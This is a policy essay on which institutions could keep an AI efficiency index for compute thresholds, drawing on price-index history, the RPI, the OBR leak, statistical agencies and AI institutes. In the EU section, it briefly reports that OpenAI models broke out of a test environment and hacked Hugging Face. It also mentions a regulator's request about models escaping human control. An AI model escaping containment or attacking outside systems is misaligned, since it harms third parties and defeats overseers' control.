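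BLS also revised its index in stages rather than simply adopting the commission's number. Part of the apparent bias came from a flaw in how the bureau combined prices, and part from a disputed choice about whether the index should reflect shoppers switching between similar goods. BLS fixed the flaw first. It then ran an experimental index alongside the official one from April 1997, consulted outside experts, and announced in April 1998 that it would change the formula for most goods in January 1999. It expected the change to lower measured inflation by about 0.2 percentage points a year.

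An efficiency index would need to distinguish between corrections and changes in method. If the custodian copies the wrong number of training tokens, it should correct the figure at once. A decision to include reinforcement learning would change what the index measures, so people should have a chance to object.

It is less clear whether the commission was right about the size of the bias. In a follow-up published in 2000, GAO asked the five former members how much bias remained, but did not assess whether their estimates were valid. About two decades after the report, Brent Moulton, a former BLS economist whose research the commission had used, put the remaining bias at 0.85 points, according to a column in the Sun Journal. A single review evidently could not settle the question, and the commission itself had asked for a permanent, rotating panel of experts to report to Congress about every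 three years. A similar panel for an AI index would have to report at least once a year.

### A regulator that withdraws official status

Britain's Retail Prices Index (RPI) shows what a standing reviewer can do, and what happens if its verdict has no legal effect. At the lowest level of calculation, the RPI takes a simple average of price ratios, known as the Carli method. If one shop doubles its price from £1 to £2 and another halves its price from £2 to £1, the ratios are 2 and 0.5. Their average is 1.25, so the method shows a 25 percent rise even though the shops have only swapped prices. The geometric mean, √(2 × 0.5), is 1 and shows no change.

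Researchers at the Office for National Statistics (ONS) found that no other country used the Carli method at this level. In January 2013, the head of the statistical service agreed that the RPI did not meet international standards, but kept the formula because bonds, pensions and business contracts depended on it. The UK Statistics Authority's *Assessment of compliance with the Code of Practice for Official Statistics* (2013) then cancelled the RPI's status as a "National Statistic", citing the poor method and the decision to freeze it.

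This was a creditable decision, since the UK Statistics Authority was judging the work of ONS, which it also oversees. The law still required ONS to publish the RPI every month, now with a warning attached. Years later the Authority's chair was still worried about the index's "widespread use".

Fixing the RPI has taken even longer. In 2019 the Authority proposed to calculate it with the methods of a better index, but until 2030 the law let the finance minister veto changes that would seriously harm holders of certain government bonds. HM Treasury and UK Statistics Authority's *A Response to the Consultation on the Reform to Retail Prices Index* (2020) set the change for February 2030, 17 years after the RPI lost its status.

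A statute for an efficiency index should specify what happens if a reviewer withdraws approval. The simplest rule would freeze the threshold at its last approved value for a fixed period, during which the custodian must repair the method or the regulator must set a threshold itself. The deadline is essential because a developer that preferred the frozen value would have no reason to want it replaced quickly.

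### An investigation into an early release

The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), Britain's independent budget watchdog, accidentally made its November 2025 forecast available online before the finance minister's budget speech. The BBC (2025) reported that journalists found it by guessing its web address, which followed the pattern of earlier ones. The OBR published its own investigation five days later and called the early release its worst failure in 15 years. Its chair, Richard Hughes, resigned the same day.

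That quick investigation found 43 early downloads. *Early access to OBR Economic and Fiscal Outlook* (2026), by the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), used additional logs and found at least 24,701. Since the previous afternoon, somebody had been trying the address, almost certainly with an automated program. After 520 failed requests, the requester got the file at 11:35, within minutes of the upload. The OBR renamed the file at 12:07, but copies remained on another company's servers. The NCSC found no evidence of hostile cyber activity and agreed that the cause was a badly configured website.

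The March 2025 forecast had leaked the same way, with 16 early downloads. The UK government's *Budget Information Security Review* (2026) explains that nobody can check whether earlier forecasts leaked, because the host kept its logs for only 12 months. A custodian should keep access logs for at least the five years that IOSCO recommends for other records. It should also have an outside specialist try to break into its publishing system before the first release.

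The remedy made the OBR less independent. A speaker in the parliamentary debate recorded in Westminster Brief's *OBR* noted that the OBR had run its own website, apparently to keep its distance from the Treasury. According to the Office for Budget Responsibility's *Annual report and accounts 2025-26* (2026), the Treasury published the March 2026 forecast for it on the government's main website. The OBR reports no political pressure on its analysis, but a custodian that uses a government website should still control the release itself, so that a ministry cannot hold back an awkward value.

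### Correcting a value that has already changed the law

Suppose the custodian publishes an index of 3.0, which lowers a threshold of 10^26 FLOP to 3.3 × 10^25. A developer then trains a model with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and the law covers it. Six months later, the custodian discovers that the company whose model determined the index had left a stage of reinforcement learning out of its reported compute. That model had used 25 percent more compute than reported, so the index should have been 3.0 ÷ 1.25, or 2.4. The threshold should have been 4.2 × 10^25 FLOP, and the law should not have covered the developer's model.

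The custodian should at least publish the error, its effect and the correction. The Scottish Fiscal Commission's *Fiscal Sustainability Report* (2025) received a correction notice of this kind in December 2025, after the commission found two errors in its projections. The consequences for the developer depend on the law.

| Rule | Effect on the model trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | Main drawback |
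|---|---|---|
| No retroactive effect | It stays covered, and only later training runs get the higher threshold | The developer keeps duties that rest on a mistake |
| Grace period for newly covered models | None, because the correction removes duties | In the opposite case, a capable model escapes its duties for a while |
| Ignore changes of less than 25 percent | It stays covered, because the index fell by only 20 percent | A known error stays in the law |
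| Limit each change in the threshold to 10 percent a quarter | It drops out after two quarters | The threshold cannot keep up with fast progress |

US income tax is a working example of the first rule. Since 2018 the tax brackets have followed the chained CPI. BLS releases this index in preliminary form and revises it several times (Washington Statistical Society slides, 2014). The law uses the latest values available on a set date each year. Later revisions do not change that year's taxes, but they are used in the next year's calculation.

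A threshold could work the same way, except that a developer's continuing duties, such as reporting incidents, should end if a correction shows that the law should never have covered the model. A fine for ignoring the threshold while it was in force should stand. Otherwise developers with models near it would be tempted to disobey and hope for a revision.

If the index had instead risen from 2.4 to 3.0, the same model would have started outside the law and would now be above the threshold. It would be unfair to punish the developer for not complying earlier, but exempting the model permanently would defeat the law's purpose. The regulator could designate the model individually, as the European Commission can, and give the developer a few months to comply. The RPI shows that such allowances can last a long time when the people who benefit have a veto.

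Error margins suit ordinary statistical noise better than known mistakes. They stop the threshold from jumping whenever the estimate shifts slightly, but few courts would accept a regulator knowingly applying a wrong figure. A regulator could also use the margin to create a middle band. With a range of 2.2 to 4.1, developers of models above 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP would have full duties, while developers of models between 2.4 × 10^25 and 4.5 × 10^25 would only have to notify the regulator and submit the model to a capability test. The model in the example would have fallen in this band before the correction, so the mistake would have burdened its developer much less.

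A cap limits the damage from any single bad value, whether from error or manipulation, but it must leave room for real progress. If methods improve threefold a year, the threshold has to fall by 24 percent a quarter, so a 10 percent cap would leave it further behind each quarter. The cap should therefore exceed the expected quarterly change, and the regulator should be able to lift it when the outside teams agree on a larger one.

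Even with these rules, the index's keeper would still need to correct the series itself. In the 1980s BLS improved its treatment of homeowners' costs but did not revise the earlier figures. That left the version of the CPI used for Social Security 4.7 percent higher than it would have been under a consistent method. The Boskin Commission cited a Treasury estimate that this had added $271 billion to the federal debt by 1996, including interest. BLS researchers later recalculated inflation from 1978 to 1998 with then-current methods, as Internet Scout's *CPI Research Series Using Current Methods, 1978-98* describes, but the government had already paid the benefits.

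An efficiency index could lock in an error in the same way. If the custodian left the mistaken 3.0 in place and measured only new progress from there, a further threefold improvement would take the index to 9.0 instead of 7.2, and the threshold to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 1.4 × 10^25. Every later threshold would also be 20 percent too low. The custodian should recompute the whole series from the base date whenever it finds a mistake, even if the law protects everyone who relied on the old figures.

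## National statistical agencies as custodians

National statistical agencies are natural candidates to keep an efficiency index because they have been correcting and re-linking price indexes for generations. The United States has 16 recognised government agencies whose main work is producing statistics, including BLS, the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) and the Census Bureau. Most European countries have one main institute.

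### What protects a statistical agency

A statistical agency is part of the government whose record it measures, so it needs rules that limit ministers' power over it. In the United States, the 2018 version of CIPSEA, the confidentiality statute, also requires the 16 recognized statistical agencies and units to produce accurate and objective statistics. The Office of Management and Budget's *Fundamental Responsibilities of Recognized Statistical Agencies and Units* (2024), usually called the Trust Regulation, turns these broad duties into detailed rules. Each agency chooses its own methods and decides what to publish and when. It must announce the dates of its regular releases before the year begins and explain any later change. Its parent department cannot require approval of the content of a release, and the department's staff may not comment publicly on the figures before they come out.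 The agency alone decides who sees its confidential data, which keeps the data away from regulators in the same department.

These rules would suit an efficiency index. A Commerce Secretary who wanted a higher threshold could not lawfully order BEA to use different tests or withhold an inconvenient value.

The rules that protect statistical agencies do much less to protect the person in charge. The commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics serves for four years "unless sooner removed". The Trust Regulation had been in force for less than eight months when President Trump dismissed the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, in 2025. Congress could try to limit the grounds for dismissal, but *Trump v. Slaughter* makes that risky. According to NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026), Chief Justice Roberts accepted that some offices created by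 Congress carry no executive power, but the examples were courts and the Federal Reserve, so the head of a statistical agency cannot count on the exception.

Enforcement is also weak. Each parent department's inspector general, an internal watchdog, must review compliance at least every three years, and the first reviews can start on 10 December 2026. Alder reported in FedScoop, a news site, that agencies have until the same day to revise any of their own rules that hinder compliance. But the president can dismiss inspectors general, and removed more than a dozen in January 2025. The Office of Management and Budget, which is part of the president's office, can also amend the regulation. A statute for an efficiency index should therefore copy the rules it needs instead of relying on the regulation.

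Since 2015, EU Regulation 223/2009 has given the head of each national statistical institute sole responsibility for the methods, content and timing of European statistics. The head may not take instructions from the government, and may not be dismissed for reasons that compromise professional independence, meaning a statistical body's freedom from political or commercial direction. These rules bind member states directly, and the European Commission can take a country to court for breaking them. They apply only to statistics that EU law calls for, so they would cover an efficiency index only if EU law called for one.

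The European Statistics Code of Practice, last revised in 2017, adds 16 principles on matters such as release calendars, adequate resources and the correction of errors. The regulation refers to the Code, but the Code's detailed standards depend mostly on peer review for enforcement. Every few years, statisticians from other countries visit an institute and publish recommendations. A government can ignore these, though doing so does some damage to its reputation.

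Britain relies more on its watchdog, the UK Statistics Authority. A 2007 law placed ONS under the Authority, which answers to Parliament instead of a minister. The Authority must publish a code of practice and assess statistics against it. Producers have a legal duty to follow the code for statistics that pass, but the law bars anyone from suing them if they don't. Ministers kept the power to set the rules on early access, which let officials see some figures up to 24 hours before release. ONS chose to end early access to its own figures in 2017. For an index used to decide who is regulated, the statute itself should forbid early access.

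### From a price index to a pension payment

Statistical agencies already produce numbers that automatically take legal effect. The largest American example is in Social Security, which pays pensions and disability benefits. Congress voted on each benefit increase until the 1970s, but a 1972 law tied benefits to the consumer price index starting in 1975.

BLS computes the index, using a version that covers urban wage earners and clerical workers. The Social Security Administration then averages the values for July, August and September and compares them with the same months of the year before:

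increase = (this year's third-quarter average ÷ last year's) − 1

The Social Security Administration rounds the increase in the third-quarter average of the consumer price index (CPI-W) to the nearest tenth of a percent. The average rose from 308.729 in 2024 to 317.265 in 2025, or 2.76 percent, so benefits went up by 2.8 percent in January 2026. A retiree who had received $2,000 a month got $2,056. If the index falls, benefits stay the same.

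The Social Security Administration has no say in whether the increase is deserved or affordable. BLS has more discretion because it chooses how to calculate the index, and its 1999 change of formula slightly lowered the increases that followed. Congress can also override the result, as it did in 1983 when it postponed that year's increase by six months to save money.

In 2000, BLS found a software error in the housing part of the index that had made the previous increase in payments 2.4 percent instead of 2.5. Even an error of a tenth of a percentage point was hard to undo once it had reached people's payments, and Congress passed a law that December to make up the difference.

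A government shutdown can also interrupt an official index. During the 2025 shutdown, BLS recalled staff to publish the September index, nine days late, so that the Social Security Administration could meet its legal deadline. BLS could do this because it had already collected the September prices. If the shutdown had begun a month earlier, Social Security's formula would have lacked one of the three months it uses. A law that ties a compute threshold to an index should specify which value applies when one is missing.

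An efficiency index could use the same division of labour between a statistical agency and the AI regulator.

### Adjusting for quality

Statisticians also know how to solve a problem very similar to measuring algorithmic progress. If laptops become faster but cost the same, a price index for laptops should fall. One common method, hedonic regression, estimates how much buyers pay for better features and treats the remaining change in price as a trend over time:

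ln(price) = a + b × features + d × year

For an efficiency index, training compute takes the place of price, and a model's performance takes the place of its features:

ln(training compute) = a + b × performance + d × year

If d is −1.1, the compute needed for a given performance falls to e^−1.1, or about a third, each year. The index therefore triples.

BEA introduced a quality-adjusted price index for computers in 1985, developed with researchers from IBM, then the dominant computer maker. This is an encouraging precedent for learning from industry, but IBM's legal duties did not depend on the index. An AI developer that helped BEA design an efficiency index would be helping to decide how much regulation applied to it.

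Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, have since adjusted AI output itself for quality. The Bank of Canada published the study in its staff series in June 2026, though the views are the researchers' own. They converted the electricity used by AI data centres in the United States into running hours for each type of chip, then multiplied those hours by rental prices to get total spending. For lack of data, they assumed that half of the compute went to training and research and half to inference (running finished models).

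| Year | Spending on AI compute | Compute, in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip | Growth in quality-adjusted training output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $37 billion | 1.1 million | n/a |
| 2024 | $90 billion | 3.4 million | 782% |
| 2025 | $219 billion | 10.7 million | 788% |

Korinek and McKelvey adjusted training output for quality using an estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues that the compute needed for a given performance falls by about two-thirds a year. They multiplied the 3.1-fold growth in physical compute in 2024 by a gain of nearly threefold from better algorithms, and found that training output became almost nine times as large.

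For inference, they tracked the price of the cheapest model at each level of performance on OpenRouter, an online marketplace for AI models. That price fell by 97 percent a year, or 94 percent after adjusting for the longer answers models now give. Combining the two halves, they estimate that quality-adjusted AI production grew by 2,290 percent in 2024 and 2,271 percent in 2025.

The paper shows how an official series could use a measure of algorithmic progress, but it doesn't provide a new measure. If Korinek and McKelvey had used Scher's median rate of 16× a year, their estimate of training output would have grown about fiftyfold in 2024 instead of ninefold. Inference prices can't show which rate is right, because they also fall when chips get cheaper or companies accept smaller profits. Korinek works at the Anthropic Institute, though this paper wasn't part of his work there, and a custodian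 would often find that the leading experts have similar ties.

An agency would also have to accept much larger adjustments than it is used to. According to Korinek and McKelvey, statisticians treat quality-adjusted price falls of 20 to 30 percent a year as outliers, whereas threefold algorithmic progress corresponds to a fall of 67 percent. Coyle and Poquiz (2025) write in *Making AI Count* that the usual techniques work best on goods such as cars, whose features are visible and fairly stable. Improvements in AI services change quickly and are harder to observe.

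### Data, staff and speed

Coyle and Poquiz also found large gaps in what official statistics currently record about AI. In an ONS survey from 2023 and a separate government survey from 2024, about a fifth of British firms were using or testing AI. But such surveys usually record whether a firm uses AI, not which services it buys or how much it spends. Coyle and Poquiz recommend more detailed surveys and data-sharing partnerships with technology companies. They expect that getting developers to describe their training data will be difficult, and the custodian of an efficiency index would also have to ask for this information.

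*Counting AI*, a Brookings Institution proposal, describes a "Generative AI Intensity Index" designed to avoid the burden of surveys. AI providers already count the tokens their models process. They would convert these counts into a common unit and report them by industry and region. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology would write the measurement rules, an interagency task force would run the index, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis and the Bureau of Labor Statistics would build AI measures into their own statistics. The index would supplement surveys such as the Census Bureau's, in which about 18 percent of firms said in December 2025 that they had used AI in the previous two weeks.

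Under this plan, providers would combine and anonymise the data before sharing them. That would protect their customers, but the government could not check the totals against the original records. This risk is modest for a measure of how widely people use AI, but it would be unacceptable for an index that determines the same companies' legal duties.

These three works are about measuring AI's place in the economy. None proposes making a statistical agency the custodian of a regulatory threshold.

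Staffing is a bigger obstacle. Heckman (2026), in *Staffing cuts are leaving federal statistical agencies stretched thin*, reported in July that cuts had hit BLS and the Census Bureau hard, and that experts expected the lost expertise to take time to replace. Machine-learning specialists would be even harder to recruit because the general federal pay scale stops a little below $200,000 a year and leading developers pay far more. The Trust Regulation offers a partial solution by letting agency heads designate outsiders as agents, who can then work with confidential data under the same legal penalties as employees. An agency could bring in university researchers for a few weeks each quarter, provided they had not recently worked for the developers.

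Computing power is an easier problem. If an hour on an A100 chip costs $2, a test run of 10^24 FLOP would cost about $1.8 million. An agency the size of BLS, which has a budget of roughly $700 million, could manage several such runs a year if Congress paid for them separately. A run of 10^26 FLOP would cost a hundred times as much, or about a quarter of that budget, so the agency would still have to extrapolate from smaller runs.

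Statistical agencies can update an index quickly, but they are slow to change how they calculate it. BLS publishes its consumer price index about two weeks after the end of each month. But Korinek and McKelvey cite an estimate that the index overstated telecommunications inflation by about 2.3 percentage points a year because BLS was slow to include mobile phones. A similar delay in counting the gains from reasoning models could leave a compute threshold ten times too high.

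### Politics and survey cooperation

A statistical agency might reasonably refuse to keep the index. Its other statistics depend on people trusting it enough to answer its questions. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, for example, collects most of the prices in its Consumer Price Index from businesses that take part voluntarily. The Congressional Research Service's *Fundamental Responsibilities of Recognized Statistical Agencies and Units, the Trust Regulation* (2025) quotes a finding by Congress that declining trust in confidentiality "adversely affects both the accuracy and completeness of statistical analyses". If businesses came to see the agency as part of the AI regulator, some might stop cooperating.

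Losing that trust could be expensive. Bloom, Groshen and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Reliable Statistics*, measured how economic policy uncertainty rose after McEntarfer's dismissal and estimated the effect on the economy. They conclude that preserving trust in official statistics is worth about $25 for every $1 of the agency's budget. This is a rough estimate from a single event, and the dismissal's effect is hard to separate from that of other news because President Trump had announced new tariffs on dozens of countries the evening before.

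The census shows more directly what happens when a statistic has legal force. Its count determines how many seats each state gets in the House of Representatives. In 2018 the Commerce Secretary decided to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census. Census Bureau researchers warned that fewer households with noncitizens would reply, and the Supreme Court blocked the question in 2019 because the official reason for it was contrived. A large trial of the question that year found little difference in the overall response rate, although replies fell slightly in areas with more noncitizens. The legal stakes attracted political interference, but it damaged cooperation less than many people had feared.

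Existing indexation is the best reply to the objection, because it suggests that giving a number legal force does not make it politically dangerous. BLS's price data have determined Social Security increases since 1975 and income tax brackets since 1985, and businesses still report their prices. When a president dismissed the commissioner, he complained about employment figures, which have few automatic legal effects.

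But price indexation is an easier case in two respects. Businesses that report prices to BLS gain or lose almost nothing from the result, whereas AI developers would supply data that could change their own duties. The disputes over method are also much smaller, since the 1999 change of formula had a tiny effect compared with the gap between Scher's two rates. With that much at stake, developers and politicians would have good reason to attack the agency's methods.

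The most likely harm is therefore political pressure on the agency's leaders and budget, which would affect everything else it publishes. An administration that removed the director of BEA over an efficiency index would also remove the person responsible for GDP statistics. Congress could reduce this risk by creating a separate statistical unit for AI, but the unit would have to build its own staff and reputation from scratch.

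## Government AI institutes as custodians

A government could give the index to a body that already employs people to test AI models instead of creating a new statistical unit. The United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and Britain has the AI Security Institute. The European Union has the AI Office, which can call on the European Commission's research service and a panel of outside scientists. None appears to publish an efficiency index, and only the AI Office can force developers to answer questions.

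| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Commerce Department decisions, with no statute of its own | Part of a government department, with no statute of its own | A Commission decision, with enforcement powers under the AI Act |
| Control over the head | The Commerce Department appoints and can remove the director | The director is a civil servant in a minister's department | The Commission appoints the director and can move them |
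| Money and staff | About $15 million in fiscal 2026 | About £66 million a year and over 100 technical staff in 2025 | About 40 people in the AI safety unit in autumn 2026, paid from the EU budget |
| Access to models | Voluntary | Voluntary | Compulsory for models on the EU market |
| Most relevant work | Comparisons of Chinese and American models | Trends in what models can do | A 2025 study of compute thresholds |

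### What CAISI may do

CAISI began as the AI Safety Institute, set up under President Biden's 2023 executive order, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. The Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. Congress funds the centre but has not defined its duties in law, so a Commerce Secretary can change them with an announcement. The administration's AI Action Plan assigns it many tasks, but IFP, a Washington think tank, points out that these are only recommendations and not legally binding.

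IFP puts CAISI's current funding at about $15 million a year, made up of $10 million from Congress and half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. Congress gave NIST $1.85 billion in total, according to a letter from House members (2026), so CAISI's $10 million was about half a percent of that. IFP estimates that each technical employee costs around $350,000 a year, so $15 million would pay for about 43 of them if CAISI spent it on nothing else.

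The administration requested $27 million for fiscal 2027, partly to assess AI progress in the United States and abroad. That work could include an efficiency index. IFP thinks CAISI needs at least $84 million to complete its tasks in the Action Plan, but that estimate includes few staff for testing general capability, because companies already do it well. An index would need that testing done by someone other than the companies. Under IFP's formula, only about $5.7 million of the $84 million would go to computing. That would cover three test runs of 10^24 FLOP, at $1.8 million each, and leave almost nothing for other tests.

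The federal government has already chosen an official outside NIST to decide, for one purpose, which models are frontier models. The White House's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets up a classified process for testing models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides when a model counts as a "covered frontier model". NIST's director, acting for the Commerce Secretary, is only one of the officials whom the responsible departments consult. That role was a late addition, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR.

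This threshold depends on what a model can do, so it needs no efficiency index. It has few consequences for now, because participation is voluntary and the order rules out using it to create mandatory licensing. But if Congress later attached duties to the NSA's designation, developers' obligations would depend on tests they could not see.

The order that President Trump signed on 29 September did not change this division of work. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes it as an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". According to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), it also requires the president's science adviser to propose a new legal definition, but leaves existing statutes and regulations as they are. A new definition could eventually affect which systems a compute threshold covers, but the order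 assigns the drafting to the White House, and that task is separate from measuring algorithmic progress.

On the same day, six companies signed an accord with the White House. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Audits could in principle check training records, but a voluntary accord gives CAISI no right to demand them.

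Proposals in Congress would give CAISI more security. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft from June 2026, would authorise $100 million a year for the centre from 2027 through 2029, according to Tech Jack Solutions, a consultancy. That is more than IFP estimates the centre needs. But Congress would still have to appropriate the money, and opposition to a clause overriding state laws could stall the draft. A bill from Representative Lieu's office also has a section on the centre that would amend the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. An administration would find it harder to abolish or redirect the centre if it were written into that Act. To keep an index, the centre would also need the power to collect training records and a legal duty to keep them confidential.

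### Testing a model does not reveal its efficiency

Government AI institutes mostly measure what models can do. Like OpenAI's loss record, their test scores cannot show whether methods have become more efficient unless the developer also discloses how much compute it used to train the model.

In September 2025, for example, CAISI compared three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, with American ones on 19 benchmarks. Among other results, it found that one American model cost 35 percent less to use, on average, for similar performance. That is a useful measure of efficiency in running a finished model, but readers can infer little from it about training efficiency. DeepSeek had published enough to estimate the pretraining compute of V3, the base of all three models. V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by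 the standard approximation. OpenAI and Anthropic had published no such figures for the leading models in the comparison, so CAISI's readers could not tell which country's training methods were more efficient.

The UK institute has a longer record of tracking how AI models' abilities change. In December 2025 it reported that the length of cyber tasks models could complete unaided was doubling roughly every eight months. Bigger training runs, better methods and more computation at the time of use all contribute to a trend like that, and an index would have to separate their effects.

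Better testing can also be mistaken for algorithmic progress. IFP notes that a model's results depend increasingly on its scaffolding, the software that lets it use tools and work through a long task, and that evaluators have to experiment to find the best setup. If an institute tests a new model with better scaffolding than it used for the old one, it will credit the gain from scaffolding to training. On the scale used in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, where k averages 0.168, an extra 0.1 points of capability from scaffolding would look like a gain of e^(0.1 ÷ 0.168), or 1.8×, in training efficiency. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would fall to 5.5 × 10^25 even though training had not improved. The institute would have to retest old models whenever its testing methods improved.

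None of this disqualifies the institutes, because their capability tests provide half of what the calculation needs. The other half is the developer's compute figures and evidence of what older methods would have achieved, which testing a finished model does not provide.

### British expertise without legal powers

Of the three, the UK AI Security Institute probably has the most technical capacity. It grew out of a government taskforce in 2023 and is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Civil service rules require the department to hire officials on merit, so ministers have less say over who runs the institute than the Commerce Secretary has over who runs CAISI. But ministers can change the institute's mission or close it without asking Parliament. In 2024 the government said it would put the institute on a statutory footing and make developers' voluntary testing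 agreements binding, but no such law appears to have passed.

The UK institute is better funded than CAISI. IFP calculates that the United States would need to spend $850 million a year to match the UK's spending on its institute as a share of the government's budget. A rougher calculation, based on the £66 million a year that the institute reported in 2025, gives about $360 million. Both figures are many times CAISI's funding.

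The institute also has priority access to public supercomputers, which would help it test old training methods. The largest, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips that can each perform about 10^15 operations a second. At 40 percent of that speed, it could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in a little over five days. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take almost 18 months, so the institute could check medium-sized experiments but would still have to extrapolate to the threshold.

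The British institute's weakness is that developers choose what to show it. Most leading developers are American, and Britain has no law requiring them to hand over training records. A company might let the institute test a model for dangerous cyber abilities because the results help it fix problems before release. It has much less to gain from revealing how little compute it used to train the model, especially if that would lower a threshold that applies to its next model.

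### Europe's stronger powers and smaller staff

The AI Office is the Commission department that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Commission created it by decision in January 2024 and could reorganise it by another decision, but the Act would still require the Commission to enforce the rules. Since August the Act has allowed the office to demand documents and access to models.

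The unit that uses these powers is small. It had 36 people when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). By late September it had about 40, according to a New York Times investigation summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The investigation also found that budget and staffing limits had hampered enforcement. A quarterly index would compete with safety investigations for the same few specialists.

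The powers also have a gap, because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Because of the exemption, the breach fell into what Uuk's summary calls a murky area for enforcement. An efficiency index would have the same problem, since developers may use their most efficient models internally for months, and a custodian relying on the Act might not be able to get the records until those models are released.

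The Commission also has expertise outside the office. Its Joint Research Centre, a separate department of scientists who advise on EU policy, published six reports on general-purpose AI in October 2025. One examined training-compute thresholds, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025). The others covered how to categorise models, how to identify high-impact capabilities, what safety benchmarks can show about systemic risk, whether a model's reach should count, and how to treat changes in its behaviour.

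These subjects overlap with several choices an index custodian has to make, such as which benchmarks to use and when a modified model counts as a new one. That makes the Joint Research Centre better suited than the enforcement staff to calculate the index. But a study of how a threshold should work is one-off advice, whereas an index would require the centre to collect new compute figures every quarter and defend each result.

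### What the scientific panel has done so far

The Commission chooses the members of the AI Act's scientific panel, who must be independent of AI providers and may not take instructions from anyone. It appointed the current experts in June 2026. They serve in a personal capacity, so they do not represent their employers or governments.

After a special meeting on 9 October with Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, panel members contributed questions to a compulsory request for information. The AI Office sent the request to OpenAI and Anthropic about recent incidents in which models escaped human control. It asked the companies to list every case in which a model had breached containment, whether it had affected the EU, and what they had changed as a result. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November,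 describes the meeting and the request. An index could use the same route, with outside scientists deciding which training records matter and the office using its legal powers to get them.

There is no public sign yet that anyone has asked the panel to measure algorithmic progress. At its meeting on 23 November, members discussed the scope of their first work on evaluations, cyber risk, loss of control, harmful manipulation and socio-technical risks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The published account lists no review of the 10^25 threshold. This is a little surprising, because the Commission's internal note from February had listed one among the year's priorities and the Joint Research Centre had studied the subject the year before. The Commission may be conducting the review internally, and the panel may still take it up, because the AI Office invited members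 to propose topics.

### Pressure from governments

The British and American institutes both changed their names and priorities after a change of government. Labour came to power in July 2024, and in February 2025 the British AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, with more emphasis on crime and national security and none on bias or free speech. The American institute dropped "safety" from its name four months later. *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a shift in emphasis towards standards and innovation.

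CAISI's new name does not prove that anyone has interfered with its results. Axios reports that CAISI kept testing models and published an evaluation of DeepSeek, even though people had expected it to turn from safety to speeding up AI. But a government is entitled to change an institute's priorities, and an index has to measure the same thing for years. A minister who wanted fewer companies regulated could disrupt the index without changing any figures, by reassigning the staff who compute it.

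CAISI's recent leadership has been unstable. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run the centre, then replaced him after about four days. A department official told Mitchell that the department had decided to go in a different direction (*Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, 2026). MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that Burns was replaced because the White House had realised he used to work for Anthropic.

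His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the appointment was always meant to be temporary. But the department did not publicly explain the resignation, according to Morris's *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment*. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, cited reports that the White House had forced out both men. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over temporarily, and ANSI's *Movers and Shakers* (2026) still listed him as acting director in early September. The Senate must confirm NIST's director, and it confirmed Raman in May, but it has no such role for the head of CAISI.

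The reported limit on publication is more worrying for an index. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the Wall Street Journal reported in June 2026, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out the 2 June order. Members of both parties complained. Senator Budd, a Republican, sent a letter asking the administration to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). In August, Khanna criticised what he called its refusal to publish findings on how Chinese AI manipulates content.

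Security concerns may justify holding back a report on how well a model can hack, but they apply much less to a single number for algorithmic progress. CAISI, however, lacks the legal protection that lets a recognised statistical agency decide what to publish and when. If an administration paused an efficiency index for six months while methods improved at Scher's median rate of 16× a year, the threshold would end up four times too high.

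### Dependence on developers

In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for pre-release evaluations and other research. Arrangements like these let a government test models without waiting for a new law. They also give developers bargaining power. BGR reports that an unsigned May draft of the June order would have given the government access to a covered model up to 90 days before other trusted partners. Some in the industry wanted 14 days, and the signed order allows up to 30.

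A developer could bargain over an index by threatening to withdraw. Suppose three developers have efficiency gains of 3, 3.5 and 5 since the base date, and the custodian uses the highest, which puts the threshold at 2 × 10^25 FLOP. If the developer with the gain of 5 withdrew, the index would fall to 3.5 and the threshold would rise to 2.9 × 10^25. The custodian might ask less probing questions to prevent that, and nobody outside would know.

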